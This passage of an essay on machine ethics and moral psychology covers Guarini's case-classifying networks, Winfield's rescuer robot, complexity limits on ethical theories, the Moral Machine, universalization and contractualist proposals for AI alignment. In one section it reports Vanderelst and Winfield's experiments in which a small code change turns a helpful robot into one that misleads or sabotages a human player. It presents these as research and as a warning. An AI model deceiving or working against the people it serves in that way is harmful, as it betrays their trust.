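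Guarini thought that some could. A trained network places similar cases close together, and he examined how it had arranged them. He found it hard to interpret the arrangement as fully holistic, with the effect of each feature depending on all the others. *Contributory standards* helped to make sense of it. Under such a standard, a feature counts for or against an act without settling whether the act is right. For example, saving a life counts in favour of an act that may still be wrong.

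He also considered how people revise a judgement. They often compare two cases that differ in one respect, such as two killings with different motives, and ask whether that difference justifies different verdicts. In doing so, they treat the motive as a reason that could matter in other cases too. Revising judgements therefore seems to require something close to principles, although classifying cases in the first place may not.

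Guarini's networks showed that a system can learn to classify cases without being given a principle. This is poor evidence for particularism, because principles may still describe what the system has learned. Building contributed to this lesson, since Guarini needed a trained network to examine. We learned much less about people, because Guarini chose the cases and verdicts himself, and a person might sort the same cases in quite another way. Researchers have since trained much larger statistical models on the judgements of ordinary people.

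Language models now routinely reproduce the first half of his result. They can produce sensible discussions of self-defence although nobody programmed in a rule about it. The second half is harder to repeat because finding out how a model that large arranges its cases takes far more work.

### A robot that could not choose

In 2014 Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu put small wheeled robots in an arena and marked part of the floor as a hole. One robot had to act as the rescuer. The others stood in for humans and moved about with no information about the hole.

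The rescuer had a simulation of itself, the other robots and the arena, which it used repeatedly to predict the result of each move open to it. If the "human" would be equally safe whatever the rescuer did, the rescuer continued towards its own goal. Otherwise it chose the move it predicted would be safest for the human, which usually meant cutting across the human's path so that the human turned aside to avoid a collision.

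With one human in danger, the rescuer succeeded every time. When the team sent two humans towards the hole at once, the rescuer saved neither in 14 of 33 runs, one in most of the others, and both in a few.

These failures happened because the rescuer robot decided afresh after every round of simulation and kept no record of its earlier decisions, not because it was agonising over a dilemma. When the two humans were in similar danger, a small movement could change which one it went to save. It would set off towards one, turn back towards the other, and run out of time. An instruction to stick with its first choice might have prevented many of the failures. Winfield called the robot an "ethical zombie" because it had no choice about following its rules.

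The robot's hesitation provides no evidence about why people hesitate. A person at the edge of a real hole might freeze from fear or guilt, and the robot had neither. But the lesson makes sense without the robot, since someone who always does whatever currently looks best can do worse than someone who picks a reasonable plan and keeps to it. This is a point about using a theory of consequences to make decisions, and nobody had deliberately built it into the robot. The philosopher Michael Bratman had already argued in the 1980s that agents with limited time need intentions they do not constantly reconsider. Still, Dennett thought roboticists would notice details of this kind that philosophers with tidy examples could miss.

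Winfield later showed how easily a robot like this could become harmful. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), he and Dieter Vanderelst describe three experiments modelled on a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides the prize. An ethical robot that knows the answer helps the player choose correctly. A competitive version misleads the player to win the prize itself, and an aggressive version simply makes the player lose. The difference between the robots was the tiny change in code that Winfield mentions in the joint paper.

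Only a small change was needed because helping and harming take almost the same knowledge. Both robots must work out what the player wants, what she will probably do next, and how to influence her. The program then scores each predicted outcome by how good it is for her, and reversing the score makes the robot look for the worst one.

People can also use their understanding of others to hurt them, as fraudsters do. This was already known about human morality, but it is a useful warning about copying it. A designer could give a machine an excellent theory of mind, as Wallach and colleagues recommend, without making it any more likely to treat people well. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that governments need to legislate. Winfield kept studying ethical robots as a scientific question, but Poulsen and colleagues report that he remains sceptical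 about using them in the real world.

### Theories that nobody can follow exactly

Allen argued that no agent has time to compute all the consequences of an action. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) makes this idea precise and extends it to other ethical theories. He uses computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

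Suppose the manager of a care home has a list of 30 possible improvements, such as warmer bedrooms, a new carpet and a dog. Their effects depend on one another. For example, the dog may be good for everybody unless the carpet is installed too. To be certain of finding the best combination, she may have to consider all 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years at one a second. A computer that checked a billion a second would finish in about a second, but it would need about 37 years for a list of 60 improvements. Stenseke makes the same point with the ingredients in a salad bar.

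Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as its square or cube. The manager's problem is *intractable* because each new item on her list doubles the work. A few problems are worse still because they are *undecidable*, which means no procedure can solve every case, however long it runs. Stenseke finds difficulties of these kinds in each main family of ethical theory.

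| Theory | What following it exactly would require | Where the difficulty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Finding the best plan and predicting its effects | Plans combine in too many ways, causes are uncertain, and the situation changes while parts of it stay hidden |
| Duty-based ethics | Working out what general rules imply in any situation | Rules interact with other people's choices, and logical deduction and the meaning of words bring problems of their own |
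| Virtue ethics | Learning from experience to act well in every case | A learner may need too many examples |

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The argument applies equally to people, if human thinking is a kind of computation with limited resources.

The conclusion applies to finding the best answer in every case. A problem can be intractable in general even if most cases that arise in practice are easy, and there is often a quick way to find a nearly optimal answer. Many of the results also assume that certain problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Complexity was not a problem for MedEthEx because it was limited to two actions and three duties. The difficulty returns when a machine has to decide for itself which actions and duties are relevant.

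Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. If they are right, the care home's manager has no duty to compare a billion combinations. Whether the principle also shows that consequentialism is false, since consequentialism tells her to choose the best combination, depends on which of two meanings "can" has. If she forgot the code to a medicine cabinet, she could still physically press the right four keys, but she could not reliably open the cabinet. Similarly, she can carry out the best combination of improvements, but she cannot reliably find it.

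A consequentialist can therefore say that the best combination is the right one, and that the manager should look for it by some quicker method. The theory then defines what makes an action right but leaves open how to decide. Complexity results do not refute such a theory. They are a more serious problem for a theory that requires people to follow a particular procedure, such as checking that a plan is consistent with every moral rule, if they could never complete that procedure. They also weaken the case for recommending a theory to engineers on the grounds that a machine could follow it exactly.

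This lesson about ethical theories may also help psychologists. If people cannot solve an intractable problem exactly, a psychologist who says that they maximise welfare needs to explain what shortcut they take. But the lesson came from mathematical proof, which did not require anyone to build a moral machine. Stenseke's doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), recommends developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices they will join.

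### Moral theories as shortcuts

If no agent can do all the reasoning that morality calls for, each has to decide what to leave out. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes two options: an agent can reduce *breadth*, by distinguishing fewer people and relationships, or *depth*, by looking fewer steps ahead. In its model, the amount of reasoning needed to consider *b* people and relationships over *H* steps is α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ, where α, β and *p* are constants and *p* is at least 1. If the total amount of reasoning is fixed, an agent that increases *b* has to reduce *H*. When *p* is 1 and looking ahead takes up most of the reasoning, considering twice as many people and relationships means looking about half as far ahead.

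Their example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctioning all three quickly reduces the spread of extreme views, but it also causes resentment, which spreads slowly through the connector's many links. When a planner looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores −0.088 and sanctioning the extremists alone scores −0.297, so it chooses the harsher policy. When it looks ten steps ahead, the scores are −0.715 and −0.581, so it chooses the milder policy, as it does over an unlimited future. A planner that cannot distinguish the connector from the extremists has to treat all three alike, so it cannot choose the milder policy however far ahead it looks.

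Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers in this example, so it shows only that such reversals can happen. They also suggest that ethical theories are different ways of using a limited capacity for calculation. Utilitarians consider many people in moderate depth, while contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object, consider a few people in great depth. A virtuous person relies on habits learned earlier and hardly calculates at the time. People who share the same values might then disagree because one has thought about more people and the other further ahead.

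Psychologists could test that last idea by checking whether participants agree more once they have considered the same people over the same period. The account of the theories is less convincing. The model measures every theory by how much welfare it produces over time, which is already a consequentialist standard. A follower of Kant who refuses to lie to a patient does not regard her refusal as a shortcut for estimating total welfare, and she would still refuse if she could calculate it faster.

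Kanwal and colleagues also conclude that a machine that directly imitates human judgements may reproduce the limits of human time and attention, so they would prefer moral reasoning that expands as the machine becomes more capable. Their argument is a good reason not to imitate answers that people would change if they had longer to think. But more computing power would not correct a machine's bad aims. Winfield's aggressive robot, for example, would have done more harm if it could have looked further ahead.

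## What have computational models of human judgement shown?

MedEthEx revealed little about how doctors decide. Other researchers have used mathematics from AI to describe how people judge, and they test these descriptions against people's answers. An accurate description would give a designer who wants to imitate the human process something definite to copy.

### Stored values and predicted outcomes

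Even the main supporters of dual-process theory recognise that its usual contrast between emotion and reason is flawed. Someone who would push the man off the footbridge to save five workers must care about the workers, so their calculation involves emotion too. The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2013) proposes a different division, taken from *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which a program learns from reward and punishment.

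Some of these programs store a value for each action, based on what followed it in the past. Researchers call them *model-free*, because they choose without predicting what will happen. *Model-based* programs have a causal model of the world, use it to predict the outcomes of an action, and value the action by those outcomes. In simplified form, the two calculations are:

new Q(*a*) = old Q(*a*) + α[*r* − old Q(*a*)]

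V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*)

In the first formula, Q(*a*) is the stored value of action *a*, *r* is the reward or punishment that just followed the action, and α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how fast the stored value changes. In the second, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to outcome *o*, and U(*o*) is how good that outcome would be. The sum covers all possible outcomes.

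For example, suppose a small girl's stored value for pushing people starts at 0, α is 0.2, and each scolding counts as −10. Her stored value falls to −2 after one scolding, −3.6 after two and −4.88 after three. She can forget all three scoldings and still be reluctant to push anyone.

Years later, she is standing on the footbridge. If each death counts as −1, her causal model gives −1 for pushing the man and −5 for doing nothing, so pushing is better by 4. Cushman's account needs a rule for combining this value with the learned value of the action, and the simplest is to add them. Pushing then scores −0.88, so she leaves the man alone. At the switch, the predicted outcomes are the same, but nobody has ever scolded her for moving a switch, so diverting the train scores 4. *Can Model-Free Learning Explain Deontological Moral Judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) describes a conflict between the value of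 an outcome and the disvalue of an action.

If she can drop the man through a trapdoor instead, her stored value for pushing no longer applies, so she should be more willing to kill him. A principle against using someone as a means predicts no change, since his body would still stop the train.

Ayars accepts that model-free learning explains some judgements that an act is wrong despite its good results, but raises three concerns. First, people learn to avoid many actions without thinking them immoral. A child who burns her hand on a stove will not touch it again, but she does not conclude that touching stoves is wrong. Second, if the account is right, people with different histories of reward and punishment should judge differently, other things being equal. In the example above, one fewer scolding would have left the stored value at −3.6 and the total at 0.4, and the woman would have pushed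 the man. Ayars finds very little evidence that people differ in this way. Third, people care whether someone caused harm on purpose, and the account can explain this only with unsupported assumptions.

It is also unclear which action the stored value belongs to. Parents praise a child for pushing her brother on a swing and scold her for pushing him downstairs, and almost nobody has pushed anyone off a bridge. Without an account of how the mind groups these actions, the theory can't predict how strong the aversion will be.

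Even so, Cushman's division is more useful to a designer than the advice to give a machine emotions. The robot Wallach described, which learns from rewards for praiseworthy actions, could acquire stored values without feeling anything. These values would let it act quickly but would be slow to change. If its trainers had often punished it for entering bedrooms at night, it might hesitate to enter one when a smoke alarm went off, unless it could also predict what a fire would do.

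### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die. By October 2017 it had collected more than 30 million answers from over 3 million people in more than 180 countries. Each session has 13 scenarios, each with two possible outcomes. The scenarios draw on 20 kinds of character, who vary in age, sex, fitness, social status and species. The characters may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing with or against the light.

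In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), a different team from Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, use these answers to estimate what people value. Their model first lists who would survive each choice and converts the list into counts of more general features, such as "old", "young" or "doctor". It multiplies each count by a weight, which represents how much the respondent values that feature, and adds up the results to give each choice a score, *u*. The probability that the respondent tells the car to swerve is then

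P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−U), where U = *u*(swerve) − *u*(stay).

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as swerving moves further ahead.

In one of the website's scenarios, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the light, or swerve and kill its passengers, a child and two adults. Suppose a respondent gives each person a weight of 1, with 0.4 extra for a child, 0.1 less for an old person and 0.2 less for someone crossing against the light. These weights are invented, and the example ignores all other features. Swerving saves the pedestrians and scores 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, while staying on course saves the passengers and scores 3.4. The difference is −1.3, so the probability that she chooses to swerve is about 21 per cent. If a second respondent uses the same weights but adds 0.3 for an old person instead of subtracting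 0.1, swerving scores 3.3 and the probability rises to about 48 per cent.

The model is *hierarchical* because it estimates the weights of individuals and of their group together. It assumes that individuals' weights vary around the group's average, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm. It also estimates which weights are correlated. For example, people who place a high value on babies probably also value pregnant women highly. If none of a respondent's scenarios included a pregnant woman, the model can still estimate the weight she gives to pregnant women from the group norm and her choices about babies.

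Kim and colleagues tested the model on the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 respondents. They fitted it to the first eight answers from groups of 4 to 128 people, and used it to predict each person's other five. They compared it with three simpler versions. One gave each character a value that was the same for everybody, another did this for features instead of characters, and the third estimated each person's weights separately. The full model became more accurate as they added people, and it benefited both from allowing individuals to differ and from using other people's answers.

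When only eight of a person's answers are available, knowing how other people answered helps predict that person's judgements. This is a modest finding about human morality, because the "group" in this test was any sample of visitors to the website. Its norm was an average, not necessarily a rule that its members shared or enforced.

Kim and colleagues also looked at how long people took to answer, using 22,451 judgements by 1,727 respondents in the United States. People tended to answer faster when the model gave one choice a high probability, and more slowly when the probability was near one half. Kim and colleagues regard this as evidence that their model represents how people resolve dilemmas. The pattern counts against the idea that people answer at random, but almost any account on which close decisions take longer would predict it. For example, someone who compared only the two most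 important features would also hesitate when those features favoured different choices.

The team hoped its work would help engineers build cars with human values. It did not say how a car should combine the weights of people who disagree, although it pointed to a method other researchers had proposed. A weight also does not show why somebody holds it. A respondent may choose to save doctors because doctors save others or because she admires successful people, and on reflection she might want a car to act on the first reason but not the second.

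### What if everyone did that?

The Moral Machine's scenarios all involve deaths, but people also object to acts that do no harm by themselves. One visitor who picks a flower in a public garden makes no visible difference, yet another visitor may ask, "What if everyone did that?" This question appeals to universalization, which was one of the principles in the logical design for a care robot that might tell patients their pills were sweets. Psychologists have asked whether ordinary people judge this way without being told to.

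In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), the psychologist Sydney Levine and four colleagues gave people stories in which an act was harmless if a few people did it and disastrous if many did. In one, a man is the only person on a lake who has started fishing with a new, more effective hook. The lake can support a few such hooks, but the fish would die out if many people used them. The researchers varied how many others wanted to use the hook, and participants found the man's behaviour less acceptable when more of them did. Children's judgements followed a similar pattern.

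If the lake can support five of the new hooks, the fish will survive when three people want one and all feel free to use it, but not when 12 people do. The number of interested people matters because universalization concerns only those who want to do the act. This also explains why becoming a plumber is permissible, even though society would collapse if everybody became one.

This finding is better evidence of how people make judgements than a close fit to a large set of answers would be. The man's act and its actual result are the same whether three people or 12 want the hook, so neither a rule about hooks nor a count of the harm he causes explains why judgements changed. But if participants suspected that others would copy him, they could have been predicting real consequences, so the finding depends on them believing that nobody would.

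### When people accept a broken rule

Many familiar rules have unwritten exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) study the rule against cutting in line. A customer who drops his spoon at a deli can probably ask for another without queuing again. Somebody who wants tap water can usually go to the front too, but somebody who wants a soda cannot, even if serving it would take no longer.

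The team wrote 25 scenarios, with 12 set at a deli, seven outside a bathroom and six at airport security. It recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read the scenarios for one location and said whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also rated how it would affect the first, middle and last person in line, everyone in line together and the person who cut in. Finally, they rated how much better or worse off people would be if everybody in that situation cut in line, and how often the situation was likely to arise.

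The share of participants who accepted a request varied by degrees from one scenario to the next. If people had simply applied the rule, they would have rejected every request. If they had applied it only to those who wanted the main service, such as a sandwich at the deli, they would have accepted some requests and rejected the others. They would also have sent a diabetic who urgently needed sugar to the back of the line.

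The verdicts correlated most strongly with the answers about what would happen if everybody cut in line. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that people universalize when they decide whether to allow an exception. But the same people gave both the verdicts and the ratings, and someone who already disapproved of a request may have exaggerated what would happen if everybody made it. The order of the questions made no detectable difference, so giving the ratings first did not change the verdicts, but people's disapproval could still have affected their ratings.

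People also followed the rule more directly in some places than in others. They gave different verdicts for the airport than for the deli and the bathroom, perhaps because a security line seems to leave less room for exceptions. Awad and colleagues built a network with layers for the situation, the person's ratings and the verdict. An arrow from the situation straight to the verdict represents fast, rule-based thinking, while a path through the ratings represents slower thinking about consequences or what everyone could agree to.

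In a short account of the work with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report testing two versions of this network, which used the location, the reason and a participant's ratings to predict whether that participant would allow somebody to cut in line. The better version was right 78.7 per cent of the time. The published figures for each kind of error imply that a program that always gave the more common verdict would have been right about 58 per cent of the time.

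Awad and colleagues say that their network outperforms standard machine-learning methods, but it was more accurate than only three of the four they tried. Those three scored between 71 and 77 per cent. The fourth, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees and contains no theory of moral psychology, yet it matched the network's 78.7 per cent. The network took about a fifth as long to train, so it may be a convenient model of these verdicts. Its accuracy gives no reason to think that people's minds contain the same three layers.

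### Approximating an agreement

People seem to judge in several ways, including by rules, predictions of harm and universalization, and they need some way to choose among them. Levine and colleagues (2024) describe people as imagining a negotiation when they wonder whether they may break a rule. They call the result a "virtual bargain". Someone who has run out of coffee may take a little from a colleague's desk if she knows he would agree, perhaps because he expects to run out himself one day. The same method can apply to unwritten rules such as "don't lie".

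*Resource-rational contractualism* extends this idea to moral judgement in general. This form of contractualism holds that people should do what everyone affected would agree to in a fair negotiation, because the agreement would leave each of them better off. People seldom have the time or information to work out such an agreement. According to the theory, they use less demanding methods that give roughly the same answer, choosing among them by balancing effort against accuracy.

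Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should do this too. They arrange the methods in a table by how people reach the agreement and by what the agreement covers, with the most thorough method at the top left and the one that takes the least effort at the bottom right.

| What the agreement covers | Real people negotiate | Someone simulates the negotiation | Someone reuses an earlier result |
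|---|---|---|---|
| One case | A citizens' assembly debates a particular decision | Virtual bargaining | A precedent from a similar case |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A public health body negotiates how to share limited resources | Working out how much an action would seem to value each person | Weights fixed in advance, such as equal weight for everyone |
| A rule for many cases | A legislature negotiates a law | Universalization | An existing rule |

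Levine and colleagues also suggest a formula for choosing a method. They measure the benefit of an arrangement by multiplying together the amounts that each person gains from it, compared with having no agreement. This is the *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash. It favours arrangements that share the gains, and it falls to zero if anybody gains nothing. The system should choose the method *m* that maximizes the expected value of

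Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C,

where each Δu is one person's gain from the arrangement that the method would produce, and C is the cost of using the method. The formula suits only arrangements that leave nobody worse off, because two losses multiplied together would count as a benefit.

Suppose two residents of a care home quarrel every evening because one wants to watch television in the lounge and the other wants to read there. The rule "whoever arrives first decides" gives them gains of 4 and 1 and carries no penalty, so it scores 4 × 1 = 4. A robot that simulated a negotiation might find that they would agree to divide the evening, with a gain of 3 each. If the simulation carries a penalty of 2, this method scores (3 × 3) − 2 = 7, so the robot should use it. But if each resident gained only a fifth as much from either arrangement, the rule would score 0.16 and the simulation −1.64, so the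 robot should use the rule.

The second set of numbers could equally describe the first evening with the residents' gains measured in larger units. Economists like the Nash product partly because changing the units does not affect which arrangement is best, but subtracting a penalty for thinking removes that advantage. A designer would have to choose a unit before the robot could decide how hard to think. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to state the problem.

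Some AI systems already use the less demanding methods. Developers train language models on examples of approved answers, which work somewhat like precedents, and a second program can check an agent's plan against a list of rules before the agent acts. Levine and colleagues want systems that can also recognise when a rule is inadequate, simulate a negotiation, or ask the people affected. They report that a simple prompt can encourage a model to vary its method, balancing effort against accuracy.

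Levine and colleagues propose that machines imitate the process of human moral reasoning, but not simply because people reason that way. They favour contractualism because it prevents one group from imposing its values on the rest and allows different principles in different areas of life. The psychology supplies methods that seem to work with limited resources. A machine has other limits, since it may calculate quickly but know little about the people involved, so the best mixture of methods for it may differ from ours.

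Kanwal and colleagues cite Levine and colleagues' proposal but give contractualism a different role. Levine and colleagues treat agreement as the ideal, and calculating total welfare can be a shortcut to it. Kanwal and colleagues instead treat total welfare as the ideal, and their contractualist shortcut is to judge each action by how it affects whoever fares worst. They also worry about copying human limits. Levine and colleagues could reply that their system would use a better method whenever it had the resources, and they say that other researchers could apply their approach to a different ideal, such as utilitarianism.

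A more general objection concerns people in a weak bargaining position. If an agreement only has to leave each person better off than she would be without it, a patient who depends entirely on her carers may have to accept very little. Someone with advanced dementia can no longer negotiate, and an infant has never been able to. A robot could simulate what they would ask for, but its designer would first have to decide where the bargaining starts.

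### Twenty people discuss a kidney

The models described so far mostly work from short answers and ratings. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024 about who should receive a donated kidney, and asked for their reasons. They chose lay people because earlier studies had covered doctors and patients.

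Participants imagined being community members on a hospital committee designing the rules. They first said which facts about a patient should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs. The descriptions covered the years of life each patient would probably gain, dependants, obesity, expected working hours, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes. All 20 participants saw the same second and third pairs, and they split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

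Participants disagreed about which facts mattered, and they also used the same fact in different ways. Some counted time on the kidney waiting list because it suggested urgency, some because it meant years of suffering, and some because people who had waited longest deserved their turn. Some considered a patient's drinking to predict whether he would look after the kidney, while others wanted to hold him responsible for his illness. A single weight for "waiting time" or "drinking" hides these differences, which could matter when a new fact appears. If a patient had stopped drinking years ago, for example, only those who held him responsible for the past would still have a reason to count it against him.

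Ten participants used thresholds or otherwise treated some units of a feature as more important than others. One thought it mattered a great deal whether a patient had any dependants but was reluctant to distinguish between one child and two. A model that gives each dependant a fixed weight cannot represent this view. Suppose she would choose a patient with one child over a childless patient who would live five years longer, but would choose a patient with one child over a patient with two if the first would live one year longer. If *d* is the weight of each dependant and *y* the weight of each year of life, the first choice requires *d* to be greater than 5*y* and the second requires *d* to be less than *y*, which is impossible if both weights are positive.

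A modeller could fix this by replacing the number of dependants with a feature for having any. Other habits need further changes to the model. Two participants said dependants mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was, so the weight of one fact depended on another. Several ignored small differences between patients, even in features they considered important. Some went down a list of priorities until they found a large enough difference, and others gave each patient points.

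The points system is close to the kind of model that Kim and colleagues used, and many participants said that weighing features best described their own method. When the interviewers asked for the weights, these participants could say only which features counted for more, not by how much. The interviews still suggest that weighted models fit some people fairly well, provided the modeller has chosen the right features.

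People who are still making up their minds are harder to model. Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements or said that more information might change them. One interviewee first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of how good a patient's life would be after the transplant. A model that assumes fixed preferences would have to treat one of his two opinions as an error, although changing his mind was part of forming a considered judgement.

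Keswani and colleagues conclude that a machine may need to match both people's decisions and the way they reach them. One participant worried about AI systems because "they don't think like me." Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

Twenty volunteers cannot show how common any of these habits are. Participants also gave their reasons when an interviewer asked for them, and people can sincerely give a reason that had little to do with their choice. Some confused the method they had used with the policy they would recommend. The interviews are better evidence of what people regard as a good way to decide than of the mental steps they took. A hospital might care more about what people regard as a good way to decide, since patients will want to know whether the reasons for a decision were acceptable.

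### Predicting a judgement and explaining it

A program can predict a judgement without explaining it. A nurse who has learned that one doctor always refuses requests on Mondays can predict his refusals without knowing that he spends Sunday night on call. If the hospital changes the rota, her predictions will fail, whereas someone who knew about the night shifts would expect his behaviour to change.

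XGBoost did as well as Awad and colleagues' psychology-based network at predicting verdicts about cutting in line. To find out which model, if either, describes how people think, researchers would have to change something that matters in one model but not in the other, as Levine and her colleagues did when they varied how many people wanted the new hook. For the kidney decisions, they could describe a patient as having two children instead of one. This should not change the answer of a person who cares only whether the patient has any dependants, but it might change the answer of a person who adds up points.

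Keswani and colleagues add that a model can be easy to understand and still be wrong about how people decide. Anyone can read the weights in a simple model and see how it reached its answer, but the person it imitates may have followed a list of priorities instead. Large neural networks might predict people's answers better, but they process information differently from people, and explaining their answers afterwards does not change that.

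Designers who want to imitate people's answers can use whichever model predicts them best, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. But a model that had predicted every judgement about queue-jumping in delis might be no help in an emergency department, where patients expect nurses to treat the sickest first. A machine that could work out the effects of letting everyone in a certain condition go first would have a better chance, though it would still need to know what patients and staff consider a good result.

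This research gives some support to the claim that AI can teach us about human morality. Cushman took his distinction from work on learning algorithms, and it yields predictions that the contrast between emotion and reason does not. But researchers tested those predictions by asking people questions, without needing to build an artificial moral agent.

An accurate explanation of how people make moral judgements would still leave a designer with a moral choice. In the study of cutting in line, participants seemed to consider the harm to everyone else but not the benefit to the person who cut in. Awad and colleagues say they are describing what people think is right, not what is right. A designer who copied the whole process would copy that omission, so they would have to decide whether it was a sensible way to protect a queue or unfair to people in need.

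## Is human moral judgement reliable enough to copy?

Supporters and opponents of imitation disagree most clearly about how good human moral judgement is. Arvan thinks people interpret moral principles well enough for a machine to follow their method, while Butkus finds human moral reasoning haphazard. Psychologists cannot measure how often people judge correctly without first deciding which answers are correct. As a weaker test, they can check whether people change their judgement when nothing morally relevant has changed.

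### Order and wording

Early experiments of this kind used lay people, so philosophers who relied on their own intuitions could say that experts would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the "expertise defense". *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested it on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

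Each participant rated two versions of the runaway-train case, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Everyone rated the switch case. Half also rated the footbridge case, and the other half rated its trapdoor version.

| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
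| Diverting the train | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People rated diverting the train a full point worse if they had just considered pushing the man off the bridge, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. When they considered diverting the train first, 24 per cent gave both acts the same moral rating, compared with 45 per cent when they considered it second.

The order of the cases affected philosophers no less than other participants. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent gave their two cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to reflect, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long to answer, but order affected them just as much.

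Wording had a larger effect than order. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme is certain to save 200 people, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but will otherwise save nobody. The share of philosophers who chose the risky programme in problems like this was 32 per cent when the outcomes were described by how many people would "be saved" and 79 per cent when the same outcomes were described by how many would "die".

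Both effects have replicated well. Many studies since 1981 have found the wording effect, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman had already reported order effects among philosophers in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). The 2012 study also suggested that order changed which general principles philosophers endorsed, but the later, larger study did not find the expected shift.

Each of the two explanations of the footbridge case seems to account for part of how people judge. In the ratings, people thought it less bad to drop the man than to push him, as Cushman's account of stored values predicts. But they thought dropping him was worse than diverting the train, which fits a principle against using someone as a means.

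### Defending the opposite answer

Asking people for their reasons may not get a designer past their unsteady verdicts. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found that people will give reasons for opinions they never expressed. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. One statement said that large-scale government surveillance of email ought to be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

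The questionnaire used a magic trick to reverse some of the statements participants had rated. When they turned the page, a slip of paper carrying the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions, so "forbidden" became "permitted" while the rating stayed the same. The researchers then asked participants to read three of the statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings.

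Participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong, and 69 per cent missed at least one. Independent raters read the explanations without knowing the original answers, and by their ratings 53 per cent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had given the statement an extreme rating (1 or 9), but they still missed 31 per cent of these reversals.

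Some participants may have trusted what the paper showed and defended it as best they could. Hall and colleagues also suggest that the result reveals an openness to other views that is hard to observe in ordinary surveys. Either way, a fluent justification is weak evidence that somebody held the opinion beforehand.

Psychologists call this failure to notice a swapped answer *choice blindness*. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that the effect has replicated in various domains. It is therefore better established than the exact percentages for moral opinions, which come from one group of passers-by.

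Choice blindness could be a problem for Misselhorn's care robot, which builds a profile of its user's values from her choices and comments. Suppose she ranked privacy above safety, but the robot recorded the reverse. If it then read the entry back to her, she might confirm it and give reasons for it.

### Real mice

In most research on moral dilemmas, participants don't have to act on their answers. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter said that in 20 seconds a painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five mice, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

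Thirty-four per cent of the students who only imagined the choice would have let the shock hit the five mice, compared with 16 per cent who did so in the real situation. Bostyn and colleagues note that dual-process theory would lead us to expect the opposite, because a real animal should arouse more emotion and so make people less willing to harm it to spare the others.

Earlier studies using virtual reality also found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when a dilemma was more lifelike, which gives this difference some independent support. However, the students were on average 55 per cent certain that no shock would come. Allowing for these doubts did not change the results, but the experiment still differed somewhat from a real emergency.

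Bostyn and colleagues also claim, more controversially, that answers to hypothetical dilemmas do not predict what people actually do. All the students had rated ten dilemmas in which sacrificing someone would save others. Among students asked only what they would do, those who approved of the sacrifices were more likely to say they would press the button, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no association). Among students facing real mice, the ratio was 1.35, a difference from 1 that could easily be due to chance.

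Bialek (2019) disputes the conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real choices. *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019), a reply by two of the original researchers, argues that the real-life test had at least a 97 per cent chance of detecting an association as strong as the hypothetical one. But the odds ratio and test statistic they published imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the hypothetical odds ratio of 2.14. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that hypothetical answers predict real choices just as well, though it gives designers a reason to check whether they do.

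### The same patients on another day
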